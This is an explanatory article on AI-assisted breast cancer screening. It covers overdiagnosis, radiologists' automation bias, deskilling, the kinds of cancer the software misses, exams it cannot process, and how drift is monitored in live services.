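Everyone who wrote the ASSURE paper is an employee, shareholder or consultant of DeepHealth, which does not share the data or the code. The study has no figures for interval cancers, sensitivity or stage at diagnosis. It gives reasonable evidence that a single reader does better with AI and a specialist as backup, but it cannot show whether a programme with two readers could manage with one.

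### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

In all of these studies, a higher detection rate counts as a success. But some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms or death. Doctors can't tell which ones, so nearly all the women get treatment, and some have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening that range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method.

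MASAI's figures leave the question open. Its sensitivities and interval cancer counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in that group over the two years, although randomisation should have given both groups about the same number at the start. The excess must reflect some mixture of cancers that would have been found at the next screen or later, cancers that would never have caused harm, and chance.

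The AI pathway's higher sensitivity doesn't prove that women benefited, because overdiagnosed cancers raise sensitivity too. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the AI pathway's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, compared with 73.8% for double reading. More than two-thirds of the observed improvement would have appeared without any woman benefiting.

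The worry is greatest for carcinoma in situ. In PRAIM, the adjusted rate of in-situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. In-situ cancers made up about 60% of the net gain, compared with almost half in AITIC. Among the invasive cancers, the AI group had more of the lowest grade and 29% fewer of the highest. This pattern is disappointing, though incomplete grading or some remaining difference between the groups may explain it, since it is hard to see why AI would make radiologists miss aggressive tumours.

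Eisemann and colleagues reply that some of these in-situ cancers would have become invasive and been found later, as interval cancers or at the next screen, so finding them early may be a benefit. They accept that only follow-up can show how many. They also suggest studying the women whose safety-net alerts the radiologists rejected. Some of these women had cancers that went untreated, and their outcomes will show how often the extra cancers the AI detects become dangerous.

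For MASAI, Lund University instead stresses that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The European position paper takes this as a sign of benefit "rather than overdiagnosis". That argument is weaker than it sounds, because early detection should find small invasive cancers that haven't spread, but an invasive cancer that was never going to do harm would look the same. The drop in aggressive interval cancers would be a better argument if a larger trial confirmed it.

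Overdiagnosis is less of a concern when a programme is only deciding whether to replace a human reader with AI, because the human second reader contributes to it too. Of the 204 cancers detected through PRAIM's safety net, 61 (30%) were in situ. In the English data on double reading, 30.5% of the cancers flagged only by the second reader were in situ. If AI replaces that reader and finds a similar number of similar cancers, overdiagnosis should stay about the same. The concern is greater for pathways such as MASAI's, which are justified partly by finding many more cancers than two human readers do.

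The next screening round could show whether the extra cancers found by the AI were harmless. If they would have surfaced anyway, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group at the next screen, whereas harmless cancers would produce no such difference. EDITH will record cancers found at the next screen, three years on. The comparison works only if the control women have that screen without AI. Otherwise the software will find the harmless cancers in the control group as well, and the two groups' totals will converge even if none of the extra treatment did any good. Sweden's regions are already adopting AI, which makes a clean comparison harder there.

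## Experiments on the human readers who remain

Most of the AI pathways in these trials keep one person reading each exam, often with the software's score or marks on the screen. If seeing its output makes that person less likely to catch the software's misses, the reader protects women less than it appears, and the programme would lose less by removing the reader. Researchers can test this by choosing exams on which the AI is wrong.

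### Readers who see a wrong answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
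|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. But nobody in the experiment read without a suggestion, so the gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions combines the help from right ones with the harm from wrong ones. A wrong rating also doesn't always change whether the woman is recalled. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the radiologists were responding to a simulated system, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice.

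A British experiment published in July 2026 compared mammogram reading with and without a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten people read mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI's marks. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from the same team, describes the ten as NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The final test set had 60 cases.

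On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) unaided to 39% (between five and six) with the AI. On the 14 normal exams that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. In one of these exams, six of the ten readers flagged something when unaided, but only two did when they could see the AI's three marks. The marks had suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, which the readers may have found reassuring.

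Eye-tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at the missed cancers when they had the AI, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a similar shift in a 2025 study, where radiologists with AI spent more time on the flagged areas and less on the rest of the breast. The small change in Chen's study probably doesn't explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity by itself. Some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

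The experiment had only ten readers and 14 missed cancers, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But it suggests that experience protects readers better against false marks, which they can examine and reject, than against missing ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of brain scans, tested false marks on nine readers. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without the AI and only seven with it, while very experienced readers called 19 unremarkable both times.

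*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents in Ankara on 15 invented cases with either a sensible or a misleading AI estimate of the cancer risk. Misleading estimates cut the share of correct management decisions from 77.3% to 45.3% among junior residents, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among senior ones. This suggests that training protects readers against misleading estimates, but the cases were written descriptions that already listed the abnormal findings, so the residents did not have to find a tumour themselves, as screening readers do.

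Readers can also be more sceptical of software than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists in Strasbourg acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reading came from either an AI or another radiologist. The second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading if it came from the AI, mainly because they dismissed the AI's false alarms. But they also dismissed 13 of its correct findings, and final sensitivity was lower when the AI read first (85.2% against 90.7%).

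Results from routine practice in Germany are more reassuring than Chen's experiment, but not completely. In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists using the AI sent 5.2% of the exams it had tagged as normal to a consensus meeting, compared with 5.1% for radiologists not using it. So those using the AI weren't simply accepting its tags. Yet they found only 55% as many cancers per exam in this group as the radiologists not using it. Chen's readers also found 55% as many of the AI's missed cancers with its help as without it. The exact match is a coincidence, and the German figure could be due to chance or to differences between the exams. My tentative reading of the two results is that a person who can see the AI's opinion may lose much, but not all, of their value as a check on its misses.

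### Correct flags that panels dismissed

Panels that review the AI's flags may instead trust the AI too little. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) sorted 5,489 flagged exams from the Stockholm trial by who had flagged them. The analysis included 54,991 women, slightly fewer than in the trial's main report.

| Flagged by | Exams | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled women who had cancer |
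|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

The panels recalled women flagged by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, although the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. The panels were also more likely to recall a woman flagged by two radiologists than one flagged by a radiologist and the AI, but recalls in the second group were ten times as likely to reveal cancer.

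The panels sent home 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged, and the table doesn't show how many of them had cancer. Sending them home looks like misplaced trust in colleagues, but the panels may have picked out nearly all the cancers they could see. The researchers acknowledge in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* that the signs only the AI flagged may be less obvious to a radiologist.

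GEMINI's results support that explanation. The senior readers in this study by de Vries and colleagues were told to recall women even for subtle changes, yet they recalled just 4.1% of the women flagged only by the AI, and 20% of those recalled had cancer, almost the same as in Stockholm. If distrust had been the main reason for Stockholm's low recall rate, these instructions should have led to a higher rate in GEMINI. Interval cancers among the women the panels dismissed would be a better test, and the Stockholm team plans to analyse them.

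The British arbitration study, in which Warren and colleagues found that arbitration removed most of the AI's apparent advantage, has the follow-up data that Stockholm lacks. Arbitrators often dismissed faint early signs of cancer whoever had found them, though they dismissed a larger share when the AI was one of the two readers. Among cancers that surfaced between screens or at the next one, two human readers had flagged about 51, and arbitrators kept 21 of them (41%). One human reader and the AI had flagged about 124, and arbitrators kept 31 (25%).

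Most of the readers' decisions to overrule the AI were right. They overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls and 93 of its correct ones, avoiding about 25 false alarms for every cancer they dismissed. The exams with those 93 cancers also averaged 1.27 false marks each, which would have made the correct marks less convincing.

The readers' inexperience with the tool may have mattered too. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, and their training was a ten-minute video and 100 example cases. By the end, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI. Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers how its predictions turned out, which should help them learn when to believe it.

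Sending readers fewer, stronger alerts may also help. PRAIM's safety net alerted radiologists only to the most suspicious exams. They accepted 48% of the alerts, and 38% of the 541 women recalled as a result had cancer.

### Whether readers keep their skill

A programme may need its readers back at short notice, for example if it has to switch the software off. The most direct evidence on whether doctors can still manage without AI comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths.

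Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021. They then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Healthcare in Europe reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. They found at least one in 25.3% of 734 procedures done with AI.

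The random assignment doesn't protect the before-and-after comparison from other things that changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in comments carried by Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. In Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, he also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests they may have behaved differently when the AI was unavailable.

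The AI-assisted figure gives his first objection some support. If the only change had been that doctors got worse without AI, they should have done at least as well with it as before. Detection with AI was about three points lower than before, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both figures.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

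| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to allow a fall from 28% to about 23%, and several of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work. Any loss might therefore be a temporary effect of switching between aided and unaided work. That would be less worrying than a lasting loss of skill, but a programme that switched off its AI overnight would still have a problem in the first weeks.

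The Polish result may also matter for trials. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Healthcare in Europe that earlier trials may have compared AI with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse because they used it. EDITH could have the same problem, since the same people may read with AI one day and without it the next. If that makes their unaided reading worse, AI will look better than it should. Researchers could check for this by comparing each reader's results in the control arm with their results before the trial.

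Mammography programmes could lose capacity even if individual readers keep their skill. The readers in Warren and colleagues' study read an average of 6,000 exams a year. If AI halved the number of readings and the staff stayed the same, the average would fall to 3,000, well below the NHS minimum of 5,000. A service would have to employ fewer readers or relax the rule, and readers who had left could not return quickly.

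### Repairing the check or separating the roles

Some researchers conclude from this evidence that programmes should improve the human check. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) recommends training, standard workflows and AI that explains its reasoning. The simplest fix is to hide the AI's opinion until the reader has recorded their own, as GEMINI did for its routine readers. The paper reports that radiologists in MASAI viewed each exam first without the AI's marks and then with them.

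Neither trial compared hidden marks with visible ones, so the benefit of hiding them is still an inference from experiments like Chen's. Hiding also works less well under triage, because a reader who knows that an exam will get only one reading can guess that its score was low. Programmes should hide the first reading's opinion but disclose whether it came from a person or the AI. In the Strasbourg experiment, telling second readers the source raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

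Another repair is to show readers when the AI is unsure. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that tells radiologists whether to rely on its answer or on their own judgement. Sensitivity was 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% unaided. The gain in sensitivity is large, but the study found no significant difference in specificity or in overall accuracy across thresholds, which suggests that the study was small. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger studies are needed. The guidance also can't help when the AI is confident and wrong.

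The alternative is for the AI to decide some cases and people to decide the others. Radiologists who never see an exam can't defer to the AI on it, or tire of agreeing with it, as people may when they approve a software agent's requests all day. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) finds that this division can improve radiologists' results even where the AI is no more accurate than they are. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes one version, tested on a dataset of 41,469 exams, in which the AI decides only when it is confident and two radiologists read the rest.

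Separation might also make people better at reading the remaining exams, because cancers would be more common among those exams. But Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, calculates in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half the exams would raise the share with cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%, and it isn't clear that readers would notice.

AITIC, the Spanish trial of AI-cleared exams, suggests that separating the roles of AI and reader doesn't end automation bias. Its radiologists still saw the AI's output on the exams they read, and in those exams they missed 13 cancers that unaided readers found, compared with 11 lost in the exams the AI cleared. A programme that separates the roles may therefore still need to hide the AI's output from the readers who remain.

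Chen's readers still found 39% of the cancers the AI had missed, and with no reader that figure would be zero. Separation could reduce false alarms, which is a better argument for it than the claim that readers only agree with the AI. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI recalled 1,905 women whose exams it had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls for each cancer. A programme might reasonably accept later diagnosis of 20 slow-growing cancers to spare nearly 1,900 healthy women a recall, but this would be much harder to justify if the cancers were aggressive.

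## Which cancers the AI misses

If software clears exams that no human reads, the harm depends on which cancers it misses. Sensitivity alone doesn't show this, because two readers with the same sensitivity can miss different cancers.

The counts below come from *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, in which Danish researchers ran an AI system on 249,402 screening exams. They set the system's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the average first reader's.

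| Cancers flagged | First readers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 1,252 | 1,166 |
| Interval cancers | 39 | 126 |
| Total, out of 2,033 | 1,291 | 1,292 |

The totals are almost identical, but the AI missed at least 86 cancers that first readers had flagged. Verification bias explains part of this, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if the human readers found it. Still, women with cancers in the first row get prompt treatment now, and some of them would lose it if a programme removed readers. The AI's flags on additional interval cancers help only if somebody acts on them, and the arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' British study dismissed most flags of that kind.

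Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a similar pattern from another study. AI alone found 48.6% of cancers and a single radiologist found 46.9%, but adding AI to human reading raised detection to 60.2%. The AI must therefore have found some of the cancers that the radiologists missed, and vice versa.

### A second look at the missed cancers

In the largest recent review of missed cancers, a team in Seoul led by Ok Hee Woo ran Lunit's software on mammograms of 1,097 invasive cancers (Yee, *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*). The software missed 154 (14%), including those it marked in the wrong place. It missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, the common, hormone-sensitive type that often grows slowly, and 14.5% of triple-negative cancers, which tend to grow fast and lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target. The missed cancers were more often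 small, low-grade and confined to the breast.

Three radiologists, who did not know which cancers the AI had missed, judged that 95 of the 154 were visible enough to act on. Dense breast tissue had hidden 56 of these from the software, and 22 lay outside the main glandular area. Another 12 were architectural distortions, where tissue is pulled out of shape without an obvious lump, and five were faint specks of calcium. Every mammogram in the review came from a woman with cancer, so readers working through thousands of normal exams would probably catch fewer. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the 154, according to RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*

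Cancers the AI misses may be milder on average. *Long-term prognostic implications of AI-detected versus AI-undetected breast cancers on mammography* (2026) followed 879 women with invasive cancer. Among women whose tumours the AI had missed, the cancer came back in 5% and 1% died. Among those whose tumours it had found, the cancer came back in 11% and 7% died. The difference disappeared after the researchers matched women with similar tumours and treatment, which suggests that the AI was better at finding aggressive cancers. But doctors already knew about the cancer in all these women, who had surgery after the mammogram, so the study can't show what happens when a missed cancer grows for another two or three years.

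The cancers an AI misses can be mild on average and still include a few dangerous ones. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* lists all 13 cancers that Transpara missed among 15,356 German women. The human readers found all of them, and four were triple-negative. If the programme had cleared exams scored 1 to 7, as AITIC did, it would have cleared four of the 13: one low-grade carcinoma in situ and three triple-negative cancers.

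The software did better than people on other types. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all a slow-growing luminal type. It also found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which often spread through the breast without forming a clear lump, while the average reader found seven. If this software replaced a reader, screening might therefore miss some fast-growing cancers and find slow-growing ones instead, even if it found more cancers in total.

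That is still only a suspicion. The AI found eight of the 12 triple-negative cancers and the average reader found ten, a difference of only two. Woo's much larger series shows no special weakness on this type, and in MASAI the AI pathway found more slow-growing cancers and more of the other types. But the suspicion is a good reason for a programme to record the type of every cancer it finds in a cleared exam, as well as the number.

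The evidence is also mixed on how visible the AI's misses are. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025), van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues showed 14 radiologists 15 cancers that AI had missed and 11 that people had missed. The AI's misses were smaller (a median of 9 mm against 21 mm), and the radiologists tended to find them less suspicious, though they often disagreed with each other. In a secondary analysis of AI-STREAM, a Korean screening study, the AI missed 15 of 148 cancers, and radiologists had recalled 12 of the women with those missed cancers. Yee reports in *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* that these misses were more common in dense breasts and may be partly due to the software's inability to compare earlier mammograms.

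Larger numbers from routine screening are less reassuring. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the software gave 69 of 949 screen-detected cancers less than the top score of 10, and 26 of those scored 7 or lower. Both radiologists had flagged 48 of the 69 (70%), compared with 77% of screen-detected cancers in Norway generally, so the cancers the software missed were only slightly subtler than the rest.

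Many studies don't describe the missed cancers. A systematic review, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, includes a study with nine missed cancers among 17,896 exams, but could not list features for any of them. It gives more detail on the seven cancers in the lower-scoring half of Lång and colleagues' Swedish exams. All seven were invasive, and while three were tiny and low-grade, three others measured 20 mm.

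### Groups too small to judge

Software that performs well on average can also work badly for some groups of women. Kelly and colleagues compared Google's AI with the first reader by age, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation and breast density, allowing the AI to be up to five percentage points worse, as in their main analysis. The AI's specificity met that standard in every group and was clearly better than the first reader's among women aged 50 to 54 and those attending for the first time. Its sensitivity met the standard in all but two groups.

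One was women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods. The AI's sensitivity there was seven points higher than the first reader's, but the confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher, so the researchers couldn't rule out a loss of more than five points. The other was women of mixed ethnicity, where the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower. That group had 1,132 women and only 21 cancers, so the difference amounted to one cancer.

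Neither result shows whether the AI is worse for these women or safe for them. The study included 115,973 women, but fewer than 2% of them had cancer, even over 39 months, so a small group contains few cases. Kelly and colleagues estimate that each group needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 exams. That number of exams looks too low, because at the study's own rate of 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, it would take 20,000 to 26,000. The result for the most deprived group also suggests that more are needed. Its margin of error was about 17 points either way, and narrowing that to five would take 12 times as many women, or roughly 26,000.

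EDITH won't fully solve the problem. According to its ISRCTN entry, the trial is due to compare accuracy by ethnicity, deprivation, age and breast density, as well as by AI product and X-ray machine. But a group that makes up 1% of women would account for only about 6,600 of the trial's 660,000 participants, divided between several products.

A programme could instead collect past cancers from each group and test the AI on their mammograms. Screening in England finds more than 19,000 cancers a year, so even a group with 1% of them would have about 190 a year. A few years of archived mammograms should be enough for a useful test of sensitivity. Services would need to record ethnicity properly, which Kelly and colleagues found they often don't. Until a group has been tested, a programme should describe it as untested, and it would be reasonable to keep a human reader for that group if early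 results look poor.

### Exams the software can't process

Google's system does not score exams of women with breast implants, exams with missing views, or exams with more than the standard four images. In *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, 3,028 of 39,890 women (7.6%) did not have exactly four images. Some had extra images because their breasts were too large for one image, and others because staff had repeated a poor image.

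Incompatible equipment can exclude far more mammograms. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* set out to test software on 242 mammograms from women with interval cancers, but could analyse only 119 because the others came from incompatible machines. In GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues found that the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, never reached the AI because an old coding error ended sessions on the mammographer's computer after 30 minutes without activity.

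These women still need a result, so a programme needs people who can read mammograms, however good the software is. Some women will also refuse AI. According to EDITH's leaflet from the University of Warwick (2026), two experts will read the images without AI for anyone who opts out in time.

That human service can be hard to sustain. Suppose a service screens 25,000 women a year and uses AI alone, except for the tenth of exams that the software rejects. Double reading those 2,500 exams would produce 5,000 readings a year, but the two readers would need 10,000 between them to meet the NHS minimum of 5,000 each. The service would have to share readers with neighbouring services or let their experience fall below the standard. The difficulty is smaller for AI-cleared exams, because the same people also read the higher-scoring exams.

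The excluded women are also missing from most accuracy figures. A product might perform well on the exams it accepts while women with implants or large breasts get slower service from overstretched readers. A programme should therefore report results for everyone it screens, as EDITH will.

### One blind spot at every site

Suppose one kind of visible cancer makes up 1% of the cancers found in England, or about 193 a year. A radiologist who reads 6,000 exams a year and always overlooks this kind will encounter one about every two years, and a second reader will often catch it. If a single AI product clears exams across the country and also overlooks this kind, it could miss all 193. The misses could go unnoticed because each clinic would see only a few of them over several years.

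Human readers share blind spots too, as the German readers' results on lobular cancer show. A single update can at least correct a shared software fault everywhere, but the programme has to find the fault first, so it needs to pool data on its missed cancers nationally.

The damage would be smaller if different products missed different cancers. The best evidence that they do comes from *Performance of Algorithms Submitted in the 2023 RSNA Screening Mammography Breast Cancer AI Challenge* (Chen, Partridge and colleagues, 2025), which covers a contest with 1,537 working entries. The top algorithm detected 48.6% of cancers. Recalling every woman flagged by any of the top ten raised this to 67.8%, which still left almost a third undetected. It also raised the recall rate from 1.5% to 3.5%, and the top algorithm alone would have found more cancers if its threshold had allowed that many recalls.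 Chen told RSNA that the entrants had tuned their thresholds to avoid false alarms, so different features set off different algorithms. Commercial products with more sensitive thresholds might overlap more in which cancers they detect.

Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, found more similarity between Lunit's product and a model developed in Norway. Among 120 cancers, each model marked the wrong place on one, and it was the same one. Most of both models' false alarms were over calcium specks. However, the researchers chose only exams that both models had scored in the top 5%, so some agreement was built in. The study therefore can't show whether the models give low scores to the same cancers.

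Products can differ in how many cancers they miss. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*, reports that sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% across seven commercial products tested for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one mammography product. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers and the older one to 87.1%, but the newer version did no better on interval cancers.

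EDITH's plan to run competing products on the same stored mammograms could show whether they miss the same cancers, if the researchers publish which cancers each product missed as well as how many. If they mostly miss different cancers, a programme could clear an exam only when two products both classify it as normal. At the £5.91 per exam in Hill and Roadevin's model, the second product would be a cheap safeguard, but it would be a waste of money if both products miss the same cancers.

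### A record of one failure

When a cleared exam is later found to have contained a cancer, the programme should record what happened in enough detail to find similar cases. The example record below is based on a real exam in the German study, of a 65-year-old woman whose small triple-negative cancer got a score of 2. One of the two human readers flagged it, so her diagnosis was not delayed. In the example, nobody read the exam, and the entries marked with an asterisk are invented.

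| Entry | This case |
|---|---|
| Software and rule | Transpara 1.7.3, score 2 out of 10, no mark on the image; rule: clear scores 1 to 7* |
| Exam | Four standard views, adequate quality, machine model and site recorded* |
| How the cancer came to light | The woman found a lump 16 months later* |
| Cancer at diagnosis | Triple-negative, grade 3, 24 mm, one lymph node affected* |
| Visible on the cleared exam? | Yes, as a plain mass of 10 mm or less; four of five blind reviewers recalled her* |
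| Harm from the delay | Spread to a lymph node and more intensive treatment* |
| Similar cancers | The software found 29 of 35 plain masses (average reader: 28), but only 8 of 12 triple-negative cancers (average reader: 10) |
| Severity | Serious |
| Action | Clearing continues; test this version on more triple-negative cancers* |

The reviewers should see the exam mixed in with normal ones, without knowing which woman had cancer, because a tumour is much easier to see once you know it is there. They also need a category for cancers that were not visible on the exam. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists sorted 46 interval cancers into four classes, from nothing visible to a clear miss. They could see nothing in 12 of the 19 cancers with AI scores of 1 to 7, so a human reader would not have helped those 12 women.

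The severity of a miss should depend on how visible the cancer was and how much harm the delay caused. A miss is minor if most blinded reviewers would also have read the exam as normal. It is moderate if they would have recalled the woman but the cancer is still small and slow-growing, and serious if the cancer grows fast or the delay has changed her treatment. Kelly and colleagues' division into higher-risk and lower-risk cancers is too coarse because it puts every invasive cancer in the higher-risk group, so a slow tumour that barely grew would count the same as a fast-growing one.

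The decision to stop should depend more on the cause of a miss than on the harm it did. If the software applied the wrong threshold or received damaged images, the programme should stop clearing exams at every site with that fault, even if the only patient known to be affected came to no harm, and people should read the exams already cleared there. If several visible misses share a feature or a machine, the programme should send all such exams back to human readers until it has tested the software on more of them.

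A single serious case with no sign of a wider fault shouldn't stop the programme. In the Norwegian archive, Hovda and colleagues found 12 conspicuous cancers among the lowest-scoring 70% of exams. At that rate, England would leave about 25 such cancers unread each year, so stopping at the first would end the programme almost as soon as cases came to light. Double reading also misses visible cancers. If most readers would have caught 7% of England's interval cancers, as NHS reviews suggest, pairs of readers already miss about 450 a year.

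The programme should instead set a limit on conspicuous misses in advance. If it expects 25 a year, 38 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one year in a hundred, so 38 would justify stopping use of the software everywhere. People would then have to read the 1.5 million exams a year that the software had been clearing. With two readings per exam and 6,000 readings per person a year, that would take about 500 readers, so a programme that had let them go couldn't stop when it reached the limit.

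## Drift, and monitoring after the reader has gone

A limit on missed cancers protects women only if the programme notices when misses go up. They can go up without anyone touching the AI, because its scores depend on the images it receives. Drift means any change in a system's performance after approval, and in breast screening it has five main sources:

- **New machines.** In the archive that Kelly and colleagues used, Google's AI flagged far more exams from a newer Hologic model than from an older one.
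- **Image-processing updates.** Software in the mammography machine turns the X-ray signal into a picture, and the manufacturer revises that software from time to time.
- **A changed population.** Women attending for the first time have no earlier mammograms for comparison. In the same archive the first human reader flagged 11.8% of them, against 5.5% of all women, so a month with many newcomers shifts the figures.
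- **A new version of the AI.**
- **Changed human behaviour.** Readers can become more or less cautious over the years, which alters the standard that the AI has to match.

The AI's developer controls only the new versions. Screening services buy the machines, the machines' manufacturers issue the processing updates, and nobody controls the other two.

New machines affect human readers as well. When New South Wales moved from film to digital mammography, recalls at first screens rose from 102 to 130 per 1,000, according to *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*. Recalls at later screens fell slightly, and the overall rate barely changed, from 58.6 to 59.8 per 1,000. A programme that monitored only the overall rate would have missed both changes.

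### Two months in London

The best account of drift in a live service comes from a silent deployment, in which the AI runs on live exams but its output doesn't affect care. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system this way at 12 sites of two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024, and analysed 9,266 exams. The AI typically finished 18 minutes after the X-ray, while the first human reading came after about two days.

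The researchers set each service's threshold using exams from around 2016. After about two weeks, they compared the AI's recall rate (the share of women it flagged) with the first reader's and then reset the thresholds.

| Share of women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, after the reset | 6.7% | 10.0% |
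| First reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader. Service 1 only just met that target after the reset, and Service 2 was still more than five points over.

The AI could tell cancers from normal breasts about as well in the live exams as in the archive. Given one breast with a cancer found at that screen and one without, it scored the one with cancer higher about 98% of the time in both sets. The threshold was in the wrong place, which Kelly and colleagues attribute to the eight-year gap, during which services bought newer machines and readers became more specific. They expect that resetting the threshold can correct moderate drift, but that large changes in the images may require retraining.

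Warren and colleagues report that the developer would use 10,000 past exams from each centre to set its threshold before clinical use. London suggests that those exams need to be recent.

Resetting a threshold to hit a target recall rate is risky because the extra flags may not be false alarms. If more of the women have cancer, the AI should flag more of them, and lowering the rate again will mean missing some of those cancers. In London, cancer was more common in the weeks after the reset than before. The whole deployment included only 73 screen-detected cancers, too few to tell whether the reset caused any to be missed.

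The weekly figures also fluctuated, for the human readers as well as the AI. Some of that is chance. If a service reads 400 exams a week and the AI flags 6.7% of them on average, the weekly rate will usually fall between about 4% and 9% even without drift. Kelly and colleagues say their eight weeks were too short to judge whether the AI's performance was stable.

Longer silent runs make estimates of an AI's sensitivity more precise, but only slowly. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), describe an eight-month silent run of another product, Mia, in South Birmingham, where the human readers' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses. If an AI flagged 85% of 78 cancers, the margin of error on its sensitivity would still be about eight percentage points either way.

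### An update that readers could hardly see

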